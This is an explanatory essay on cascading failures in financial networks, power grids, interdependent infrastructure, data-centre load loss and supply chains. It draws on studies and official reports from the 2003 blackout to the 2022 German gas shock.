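A's owners lose €10 million, B's lose €6 million and C's lose €12 million, which adds up to the €28 million that A lost. The network spreads the loss without increasing it, because the model assumes that default itself costs nothing.

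An extension by Rogers and Veraart, which Caccioli and colleagues also describe, removes that assumption. If legal costs and hurried sales consume a tenth of everything an insolvent bank has, A pays about €65.7 million, B pays about €62 million, and C is left with €53.8 million. The original loss of €28 million grows to about €42 million.

Real networks of debt can be very large. When Kuwait's stock market crashed in 1982, traders had paid each other with about 29,000 post-dated cheques, and their debts to one another exceeded four times the country's GDP. This example comes from an early draft of Eisenberg and Noe's paper, which accompanies a US Securities and Exchange Commission memorandum, *Meeting with Bloomberg LP* (Bleicher, 2010).

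### When more links help and when they hurt

Economists had long disagreed about whether links between banks make them safer. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale argued in 2000 that a bank with many creditors splits its losses into pieces small enough for each creditor to absorb. Others pointed out that more creditors also give a failure more routes to spread.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in the published version of their paper, show that the answer depends on the size of the shock. In their basic model, n identical banks owe each other large sums, and each bank also owes money to depositors or other senior creditors, who have first claim on it. After paying those creditors, each bank normally has a surplus of a − v. A shock ε hits one bank, and the critical size of that shock is:

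ε* = n(a − v)

The threshold is the combined surplus of all the banks. If ten banks each have a surplus of €3 million, the threshold is €30 million. When every bank has borrowed equally from every other, a shock of €20 million bankrupts only the bank it hits, because the others can cover the loss, but a shock of €31 million bankrupts all ten.

If the banks instead form two separate groups of five, each group has a threshold of €15 million. The €20 million shock then bankrupts five banks rather than one, but the €31 million shock also bankrupts only five. The senior creditors of the bank that was hit absorb the rest of the loss, so the separation protects the other group partly at the expense of depositors.

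Shared causes make the dangerous case more likely. If the shock hits p banks at once, the threshold for each falls to n(a − v)/p. With two banks hit in the example above, a loss of just over €15 million at each would bring down the fully connected network.

A financial system can look very safe until it fails. In March 2008, six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Gai and Kapadia called financial systems "robust-yet-fragile" in *Contagion in Financial Networks*. They warned that a system's past resilience to large shocks was unlikely to be a reliable guide to future contagion.

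### Did chains of default do much of the damage?

The clearing model shows how one bank's failure can cause another's, but this may be rare in practice. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013; journal version 2015) compares the chance that one bank's failure causes a group of others to fail with the chance that losses from outside the network bankrupt the whole group directly. It finds that direct losses are the more likely cause under a wide range of assumptions.

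In one example, a bank at the centre of a network owes 10 to each of four smaller banks. Its net worth (assets minus debts) is 10, and each smaller bank's is 5. The bank at the centre has to lose more than 80 before its missed payments bankrupt the others. But separate losses of 10 at the centre and 5 at each smaller bank, 30 in total, would bankrupt all five. If the losses are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10, the separate losses are about 150 times as likely as the single large one.

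The paper also derives a limit that requires no knowledge of who has lent to whom. One bank's failure cannot topple a group of others if their combined net worth exceeds:

wβ(λ − 1)

Here w is the first bank's net worth, β is the share of its debts owed to other financial institutions, and λ is its outside assets divided by its net worth. For the 50 largest banks in a 2011 European stress test, this limit averaged 3.2 times the bank's own net worth, so a typical bank could not, through unpaid debts alone, bring down a group of banks whose combined net worth was more than about three times its own.

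There are exceptions. A very large bank that borrows heavily from other banks is more dangerous than the average one. If extreme losses are common enough, one enormous loss can be more likely than several moderate ones, although correlation between banks' losses can reverse this. Acemoglu and colleagues object that the model has no senior creditors outside the network, which limits how large a shock can reach other banks. Glasserman and Young reply that ranking creditors by type is hard to justify, because both banks and ordinary customers hold bank debt and deposits.

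The case against chains of default as the main cause is strongest for the crisis itself. Glasserman and Young cite a Basel Committee estimate that only about a third of counterparty credit losses in those years came from actual defaults. Roughly two thirds came from falls in the market value of what counterparties owed, as investors lost confidence that they would pay. A bank can suffer such a loss, and have to sell assets because of it, while all its debtors are still paying.

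Banks had also made themselves vulnerable to a loss of funding. *Contagion in Financial Networks*, by Glasserman and Young, notes that before the crisis large institutions had come to rely more on short-term borrowing, and that some had very little capital. Lenders who doubt such a bank can refuse within days to renew its loans, forcing it to sell assets for cash even if no one has defaulted. Shared holdings, forced sales and funding runs therefore probably did more damage than one bank's default causing another's, although these channels are hard to separate because each can set off the others.

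### What the experts knew, and what changed

Much of the problem was visible at the time. Li had said that the choice of copula was not unique, and Fitch's staff knew that falling house prices would break their model. Coval and colleagues quote a rating analyst who wrote in April 2007 that the firm's model did not capture "half" of one deal's risk. In December 2006, a manager at the same agency had written of hoping to be "wealthy and retired" before the market collapsed. Issuers paid for the ratings, and Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from structured products, so the agencies had little incentive to act on such doubts.

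Large-scale subprime lending was too new to have a long record of defaults, and few borrowers had defaulted together during the good years. Authorities also often did not know how much each bank owed to each of the others. *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (2017) found, using data on European banks, that errors in estimates of these debts could lead analysts to underestimate contagion.

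Collecting better data became a priority after the crisis. According to Bleicher, representatives of the financial data company Bloomberg met SEC staff in August 2010 to discuss the data needed to measure systemic risk. Bloomberg's representatives urged the SEC to support open, common identifiers for companies and securities, because incompatible codes made it hard to combine different firms' records.

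Supervisors also began to run stress tests that cover many institutions at once. In its rules for trading, the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. Unlike value at risk, expected shortfall reflects how large the worst losses are. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced limits on a large financial firm's exposure to any single counterparty. These limits address direct default more than forced sales. They may also encourage firms to spread their lending more widely, which in Acemoglu and colleagues' model helps with small shocks but makes large ones worse.

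The economist Jon Danielsson argues that finance could repeat an old mistake with AI by trusting models because they work well in calm markets. AI systems learn from many examples, which finance has for everyday tasks such as detecting fraud or assessing loan applications. Past data are much less useful for crises, which are rare and differ from one another, and people behave differently during them. Danielsson expects AI to be least reliable in crises, when mistakes matter most, after banks and supervisors have come to trust it through years of good routine performance. He and regulators are also concerned that many banks may use similar systems, which could then recommend the same sales at the same time.

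This argument gives banks a reason not to judge an AI system's reliability in a crisis by its record in ordinary years. It doesn't imply that people would do better, since human experts had the same shortage of examples in 2007.

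## How power grids fail together with gas, communications and data centres

Power engineers have long planned for failures that cause other failures. When a transmission line fails, the electricity it carried moves at once to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, under which a grid with N components must survive the loss of any one of them.

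Suppose three identical lines, each with a capacity of 600 megawatts (MW), supply a city that uses 1,000 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 500 MW each and the city keeps its power, so the supply meets the N-1 rule. If a second line fails, the third cannot carry the full 1,000 MW and disconnects, and the city loses power.

The rule keeps planning manageable. A grid with 1,000 components can lose one component in 1,000 ways, two in 499,500 ways and three in about 166 million ways. Planners study some double failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers, but cannot study them all. Instead, North American operators have 30 minutes after a failure to adjust the grid so that it can survive another.

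This works well if failures are independent. If each of the city's three lines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, two or more will fail in the same hour about once in 3,800 years. If a tenth of each line's risk comes from a cause that disables all three, two or more will fail together about once in 11 years.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that it affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. The governments' investigators traced its origin to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost a generating unit near Cleveland early that afternoon. The main steps in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) were:

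| Time | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Operators stop receiving alarms, without realising it |
| 14:41 | The main server for the alarms fails | The stalled software moves to the backup server, which fails 13 minutes later |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree while carrying 44 percent of its rated load | Other lines take on its power |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree, at 88 percent | Loads rise again |
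| 15:41 | A third line touches a tree, at 93 percent | Smaller lines around Akron overload and fail |
| 16:05 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects | The cascade spreads beyond Ohio |

By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

Until 15:05, the grid still met the N-1 rule. After the first line failed, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but its operators did not know the line had failed. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first. Between the two failures, technicians restarted the server without checking with the operators that the alarms were working. The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, was also having trouble with its monitoring software.

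The three lines failed well below or just under their rated loads because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. This common cause made several failures likely on the same hot afternoon, and the power that shifted from each lost line to the next made later failures more likely. The alarm failure deprived operators of the chance to stop the cascade, though it did not itself bring down any lines. The investigators concluded that cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout.

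The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed the trees, poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, and weak support from the regional coordinators. It recommended that a single organisation develop and enforce reliability rules, according to OGJ's *Task force* (2004). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose standards had been voluntary, gained that role in the United States in 2006.

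### A model of two networks that need each other

In 2003, the grid powered the computers that helped to monitor it. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this kind of interdependence mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010. They paired each node in one network with a node in another, so that if either fails, the other does too. For example, each power station might need a particular communications server to control it, while that server needs electricity from that station.

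The model works through a failure as follows:

1. Remove a random share of the power stations.
2. Remove any stations that are no longer connected to the largest remaining cluster.
3. Remove every server that depended on a lost station.
4. Remove any servers that are no longer connected to the largest cluster of servers.
5. Remove every station that depended on a lost server, then repeat from step 2 until nothing more fails.

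For large networks with random links, a short equation gives the share of nodes that still work at the end, S. In a single network:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

Here p is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and k is the average number of links per node. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of a node's links leads to the largest cluster. In two interdependent networks with the same average number of links, a node and its partner must both pass this test, so the term is squared:

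S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

A single network falls apart when p drops to 1/k, while the interdependent pair falls apart at about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per node, the single network can lose almost 75 percent of its nodes before its largest cluster disappears, but the pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39 percent in only one of the networks. The equations give the following results:

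| Nodes removed at the start | Nodes still working, single network | Nodes still working in each interdependent network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 76 percent | 71 percent |
| 38 percent | 55 percent | 37 percent |
| 39 percent | 54 percent | None |
| 70 percent | 9 percent | None |

The abruptness of the collapse matters as much as the lower threshold. In a single network, damage grows steadily, so moderate failures give some warning of what larger ones will do. In the interdependent pair, an initial loss of 38 percent leaves more than a third of each network working, while a loss of 39 percent leaves nothing. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) attributes this sudden collapse to failures passing back and forth between the networks.

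Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected hubs, which usually helps a single network withstand random failures, can make interdependent networks more vulnerable. Most random failures hit nodes with few links, but in an interdependent pair, a hub can fail because it depends on such a node in the other network.

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a companion paper, also examines networks in which only some nodes depend on a node in another network. If few enough do, the collapse is gradual rather than sudden. Batteries, manual controls and spare communications links reduce this dependence, so besides protecting individual sites, they may make a wider collapse gradual.

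### What the model leaves out

The model tracks which nodes are connected, but not how electricity flows between them. Power spreads across all available paths, so the loss of one line can overload another far away. On the other hand, the model counts everything outside the largest cluster as lost, although a small, isolated part of a grid can keep running if it has enough generation of its own.

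Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether two measures based only on how a grid is connected match the size of the blackout in a model of power flows. They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern American grid and on a standard test grid. Deliberate attacks were more damaging than random failures by all three measures, but the worst attacks differed from one measure to another, and the measures were only mildly correlated across individual simulations. A planner who used connections alone to choose which substations to protect could therefore choose the wrong ones.

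Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) challenged the theory more directly in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, published in a journal in 2017. They first compared a simple model, in which failures spread between neighbouring nodes, with a model of cascading overloads in a power grid. The grid was much more vulnerable in the overload model than in the simple one.

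They then connected the power grid to a communications network. In the simple model, the safest design had no connection. In most of the models that included power flows, more connection made the grid safer, because communications let operators respond to overloads before they spread. The exception was an extreme case in which a communications failure immediately caused a grid failure.

The simple model therefore understated the danger within the grid and overstated the danger of connecting it to something else. The Ohio blackout fits this criticism fairly well, since the lines did not fail when the alarms did, and working alarms might have saved them. But Korkali and colleagues' results also come from simulations, and they depend on communications still working when operators need them.

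The number of links between networks can matter as well as their design. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) finds that a few links between two grids reduce the largest cascades in each, because each grid can absorb some of the other's excess load. Too many links make those cascades more frequent again. Links also make the largest cascades across the combined system bigger, even when they protect one of the grids. As with banks that lend to one another, an assessor who studies only one grid could recommend a link that makes the whole system less safe.

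### Gas and electricity in Texas

In February 2021, a severe winter storm hit the gas and electricity systems in Texas at the same time. The two systems depended on each other because gas-fired power plants needed fuel from wells and processing plants, many of which ran on electricity from the grid.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate power grid, investigated the event with NERC and regional bodies. FERC and NERC's presentation *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) put average generation outages in Texas at 34,000 MW over more than two consecutive days, nearly half the state's highest winter demand up to that year. The cold affected 1,045 generating units across Texas and the south-central United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Making the Grid More Climate-Resilient* (2021).

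The Texas grid operator ordered 20,000 MW of blackouts to prevent a complete collapse. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* reported that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. Cuts in neighbouring regions brought the total to 23,418 MW, the largest deliberate power cut in American history. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* put the number of deaths from the storm at more than 200.

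Some of the blackouts cut off electricity to gas facilities, which reduced the supply of gas to power plants. Many gas companies had not registered their sites as critical, so the utilities did not know to spare them. The power and gas failures worsened each other, as in Buldyrev and colleagues' model.

But the common cause, the cold, seems to have done much more damage than the cascade between the two systems. The FERC and NERC inquiry attributed 44.2 percent of the generating outages to freezing equipment and 31.4 percent to fuel problems, mostly with gas. It attributed only about a fifth of the fall in gas production to lost electricity, and a larger share to the cold itself. If lost electricity caused the same share of the gas shortages at power plants, the loop accounts for roughly 6 percent of the generating outages, though this is a crude estimate.

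The distinction affects what a planner should do first, because exempting gas facilities from blackouts would break the loop cheaply but would not keep power plants from freezing. About four fifths of the freezing outages occurred at temperatures that the plants should have withstood according to their own stated design limits.

### Had planners learned the lesson by 2025?

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026. Its slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describe a cascade in which rising voltage disconnected generators and their loss raised the voltage further.

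Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the part of an electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce it and raise the voltage. Many of the Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power that day. When their protective equipment disconnected them because of high voltage, the grid lost that absorption too.

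The cascade took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The three generation losses totalled about 2,000 MW, less than the sudden 3,000 MW loss for which continental Europe keeps automatic reserves, so a planner who counted only lost generation could have expected the grid to survive.

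Earlier in the day, power had oscillated between parts of the European grid, and the Spanish and French operators had followed an agreed procedure to reduce the oscillations. The procedure worked, but it also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. Low voltage during the oscillations had also led operators to disconnect some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Operators had to reconnect these manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

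As a last line of defence, automatic systems in both countries cut off customers when the grid's frequency fell. These systems were designed for a shortage of generation, when cutting demand helps, and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Cutting demand can push voltage higher because it reduces the load on the lines.

The thresholds for reporting incidents also did not capture the danger. According to a section of the final report reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026), none of the earlier oscillations met the criteria for an incident. Even the high voltage in Spain during the cascade did not count as a voltage violation, because it lasted 16 seconds and the rules required more than 30.

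According to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, Spanish rules had long required renewable generators to be capable of controlling voltage, but the grid operator did not plan to use that capability until the last quarter of 2025. Conventional plants were supposed to help control voltage, but some did not respond as required. A separate EPRI analysis found that fewer plants were scheduled for voltage control on the day of the blackout than on any earlier day that year. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it.

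Planners had therefore learned to handle several earlier kinds of failure, including oscillations and sudden power shortages, but they had not learned how the remedies for those failures could combine with weak voltage control. The panel called the blackout the first of its kind, which makes the oversight easier to understand. It also found that the solutions were already technically feasible.

The connections to other countries did not make the blackout much worse. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe had no disturbance, partly because the lines to Spain disconnected. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that doubling the connections would not have prevented the blackout or sped up the recovery (The Sun Malaysia, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*).

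### Data centres that leave the grid together

The grid and data centres have more recently become interdependent. Data centres need a steady supply of electricity, and the grid needs their demand to stay reasonably steady. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, generation exceeds consumption and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because the lines are carrying less power.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, and equipment at each end automatically tried to restore power to the line. These attempts caused six voltage drops within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that 60 data centres disconnected.

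The data centres had disconnected themselves, without any action by utility equipment. Data centres use batteries or flywheels to keep computers running during a disturbance, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some have controls that count disturbances and switch the whole site to backup power, typically after three in one minute. Staff then have to reconnect the site manually. In this case, the third voltage drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours.

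Each data centre was protecting its own computers, much as each bank in a falling market protects its own capital by selling. Together they caused a problem for everyone else, although not a severe one on this occasion. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, so the headline about narrowly avoided power cuts overstated the danger. NERC was concerned that planners had prepared the grid to lose large generators but not to lose so much demand at once.

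A much larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026. A conductor came loose from a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a preliminary figure of 2,970 MW for the first drop in load. Voltage then rose, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW switched to backup power. The faulty line caused the first group to disconnect, and that loss of load caused the second group to follow, so the event was both a common-cause failure and a cascade.

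Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW across the region run by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems. This suggests considerable resilience, but the loss was two and a half times as large as in 2024. The 2026 event also began with the failure of a single line, and the grid's protective equipment worked as designed. An N-1 study that removed the line but left the data centres connected would have missed most of the disturbance.

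NERC has been updating its rules, which had fallen behind. In September 2025, it issued recommendations on large users of electricity after disturbances that "were not predicted through the current planning studies" (NERC, 2026). The responses showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to deal with the risk.

In May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) reports that it was the third alert at that level in NERC's history. The alert set out seven actions. Among other things, planners should collect data on how each site's protective equipment behaves, identify single failures that could make many data centres disconnect together, and correct weaknesses that could cause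 such disconnections after routine faults. Grid companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for failing to act.

FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to propose the first binding reliability standards for computational loads such as data centres. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that both NERC and PJM submitted proposals to FERC in November. The first phase covers matters such as data and connection requirements, but does not set the minimum disturbance that a data centre must withstand without disconnecting from the grid. PJM expects NERC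 to add that requirement in 2027.

The proposed rules apply to sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. An earlier draft set these thresholds at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. In the 2024 event, 60 data centres cut their demand by a total of about 1,500 MW, an average of 25 MW each. Some may have been using more power than they cut, and several buildings can count as one site, so the new threshold may still cover many of them. But the threshold does not limit how much demand smaller sites could remove together.

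## How shared suppliers spread disruption, and when substitution stops it

When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines at once. A factory that loses a supplier usually has more time, because it can use up its stocks, buy elsewhere or change its product. The disruption may therefore stop at the first customer or spread much further.

### When sales measure an industry's importance

The economist Charles Hulten published a theorem in 1978 that gives analysts a reason to ignore the links between firms. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain both the theorem and its limits. For a small change in one industry's productivity:

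percentage change in national output = λ × percentage change in the industry's productivity

Here λ is the industry's total sales divided by GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4 percent of GDP and its productivity falls by 1 percent, national output falls by 0.04 percent.

The theorem is a formal version of the containment assumption. It allows for damage to other industries, but in a competitive, efficient economy, an industry's sales already reflect how much everyone further down the chain values its product, so an analyst who knows the sales doesn't need to map the chain.

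A severe electricity shortage in the US would do far more damage than an equally severe problem at Walmart, whose customers can go to other shops. The theorem gives the two equal importance because Walmart and American electricity producers each have sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, but it is a first-order approximation, accurate only for small shocks. As an input that is hard to replace becomes scarcer, its price rises, and each further unit lost does more damage than the one before.

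Suppose an economy spends 1 percent of its income on gas. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard formula for this case. If a fraction g of the gas remains and the supply of everything else is unchanged, output as a share of its normal level is:

Y = (0.01 × g^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.99)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily users switch to other inputs. If σ is 0.05, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of gas leads firms to cut their use of gas, relative to other inputs, by only 0.05 percent. The formula gives these losses of output:

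| Fall in gas supply | Loss predicted from gas's share of spending | Loss if σ is 0.05 | Loss if substitution is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.011 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.33 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.2 percent | 2.7 percent | 20 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.3 percent | 11 percent | 30 percent |

If gas supply fell by 20 percent, an analyst who estimated the loss from gas's share of spending would underestimate it by a factor of almost 14, while one who assumed that nobody could adapt would overestimate it by a factor of about seven.

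Analysts can correct much of the first error after the event by averaging the input's share of spending before and after the shock. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. The average of the two shares is 4.7 percent. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13 percent below its trend. Multiplying that shortfall by the 1972 share gives a 0.23 percent loss of world output, while using the average share gives 0.61 percent.

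In simulations of the American economy, a severe shock to oil and gas did much more damage than one to retail trade, although the two industries had similar sales. The damage was smaller when workers could move freely to the affected industry. The simulations also produced more very bad years than very good ones, even though good and bad shocks to each industry were equally likely. When inputs are hard to replace, fairly ordinary shocks to individual industries can therefore create tail risk for the whole economy.

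### What happened to the customers of damaged suppliers

A single firm should be easier to replace than a whole industry, because its competitors make similar products. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, tested this using 41 major natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. Listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, so the researchers could link suppliers to their customers. The sample included 2,051 customer firms. It excluded supplier-customer pairs headquartered within 300 miles of each other, since one disaster could have hit both.

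When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales grew by 2 to 3 percentage points less in the following year than they otherwise would have. That is a large effect, because average growth was about 10 percent and these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs. The customers did not make up the lost sales later, and their share prices fell by about 1 percent.

The damage spread only from suppliers whose products were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these suppliers by whether they made specialised goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents, and all three measures gave the same result. Other suppliers of the same customer also lost sales, much as a carmaker that runs out of gearboxes stops buying seats.

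For every dollar of sales that the damaged suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. Adding these losses together does not give the total loss to the economy, because a customer's sales include the value of the parts it buys, and rivals may have gained some of the business.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) followed a disruption further along the supply chain, using the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, they found that the disaster slowed sales growth even at firms with no direct tie to the area it hit. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. That alone could explain a drop of about 0.1 points in national growth, but national growth fell by about 0.4 points.

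Carvalho and colleagues used a credit agency's records to map the trading links among roughly 750,000 firms. They left out firms based in the four prefectures and grouped the rest by how many links separated them from a firm in the disaster area. They compared each group with firms in the same industry and prefecture that were at least five links away.

| Links from the disaster area | Reduction in sales growth, customers' side | Reduction in sales growth, suppliers' side |
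|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct customers or suppliers) | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |

Carvalho and colleagues found the same pattern among firms in western Japan, which had no power shortage after the earthquake, so power cuts alone are unlikely to explain it. The west avoided a shortage because the eastern and western grids run at different frequencies and can exchange little electricity. The pattern almost vanished when the researchers replaced the real trading links with random ones.

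These comparisons show only how firms did relative to more distant ones, so the researchers fitted a model of the economy to the data to estimate the national loss. In the model, the disaster reduced GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the reduction was only 0.21 points. These links more than doubled the estimated loss, which was still less than half a percent of Japan's output.

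### Suppliers that buyers share without knowing it

A firm two links from the disaster area had no direct supplier there, so a list of its direct suppliers would have shown no exposure. Buying each part from several suppliers might not have helped, since they may all have depended on the same firm.

Suppose a carmaker buys a chip from two manufacturers, each with a 2 percent chance of failing to deliver in a given year. If the failures are independent, the carmaker has a 0.04 percent chance of losing both. Now suppose both manufacturers need a resin from a single plant, which has a 1 percent chance of shutting down. The chance of losing both manufacturers rises to 1.04 percent. Adding a third manufacturer that uses the same resin reduces this only to about 1.001 percent, and adding more can't bring it below 1 percent, because a shutdown at the resin plant would stop them all.

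The Japanese data suggest that such overlaps are common because trading links were concentrated on a few hubs. The 100 most connected suppliers each had more than 5,000 customers, and very few firms in the country were five or more links from the disaster area. The average firm had five suppliers, and so up to 25 second-level suppliers. If links had been spread evenly across 750,000 firms, two buyers would have had only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of sharing a second-level supplier.

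Two chip manufacturers may choose the same resin plant because it is the cheapest or the only one that meets their standards. The carmaker knows its own suppliers but may have no right to see who supplies them. The researchers could map Japan's network only because a credit agency had collected lists from both buyers and sellers.

Shared suppliers can also make a firm depend on its competitors. In December 2008, when General Motors and Chrysler were close to collapse, Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, told a Senate committee that the failure of either would threaten Ford. According to testimony that Barrot and Sauvagnat quote, Ford had an "80 percent overlap in supplier networks" with its rivals. A parts maker that lost its orders from General Motors might have gone bankrupt and stopped supplying Ford.

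### The German gas debate

In early 2022, many people in German industry predicted a cascade that did not happen. Germany bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia, and after the invasion of Ukraine it had to consider losing that supply. Many feared that a gas shortage would reduce production of glass, then bottles, then medicines, and eventually affect hospital care. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6 to 12 percent.

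In March 2022, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues forecast a much smaller first-year loss, 1 to 3 percent relative to a year in which the gas kept flowing. They used a model by Baqaee and Farhi that covers 30 industries in 40 countries and allows for substitution at every stage of production. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

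Russia began cutting gas deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main direct pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Moll and colleagues later reviewed what followed. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work, although they relied largely on official statistics.

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Extra imports from Norway, the United States and other countries replaced about 33 percent of usual consumption, and users cut their demand by 20 percent, which left some gas to add to storage. Industry used 26 percent less gas. Production fell by nearly 20 percent in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in the rest of industry. GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

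BASF showed how substitution could keep a supply chain working. It cut production of ammonia, which requires a lot of gas, at its German site in Ludwigshafen, made more at its plants abroad and bought some from other countries. Its customers could use ammonia made elsewhere. Moll and colleagues cite research which found that only 300 products account for about 90 percent of German industry's gas use, and that many of them are widely traded on world markets.

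Industry leaders wrongly assumed that the whole economy was as inflexible as a particular furnace, which may have been unable to make as much glass with less gas. A bottle maker can import glass, and a drinks company can buy more cans, even if no glassmaker changes its methods.

The price of gas is another check. In the earlier example with σ at 0.05, a 20 percent fall in supply would raise gas from 1 percent of spending to about 41 percent, as firms bid for an input they could hardly replace. In Germany, the share rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent, which suggests that substitution was easier than in the example. Bachmann and colleagues had assumed a similar rise in one of their calculations, which gave a loss of about 1 percent.

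The outcome makes the highest estimates implausible. German GDP was roughly flat in 2022 and 2023, so a 12 percent loss implies that it would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent. The outcome does not confirm the forecast exactly, because nobody knows how much Germany would have grown with Russian gas.

The forecast by Bachmann and colleagues left out how falling consumer spending can reduce production and employment, though they rounded their highest estimate up from 2.3 to 3 percent to allow for such effects. In a later paper they expected power stations to use 45 percent less gas, but use fell by 2 percent, partly because French nuclear plants and European hydropower produced less electricity than usual. GDP also understates the harm to households because it does not fully reflect more expensive imports. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began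 in 1950, although gas was not the only cause.

### What decides whether a disruption spreads

The Japanese earthquake came without warning and damaged firms whose products other companies had built into their own. Germany had several months to prepare for the loss of a standard commodity. The German shock was probably larger relative to the economy, but much less of it spread between industries.

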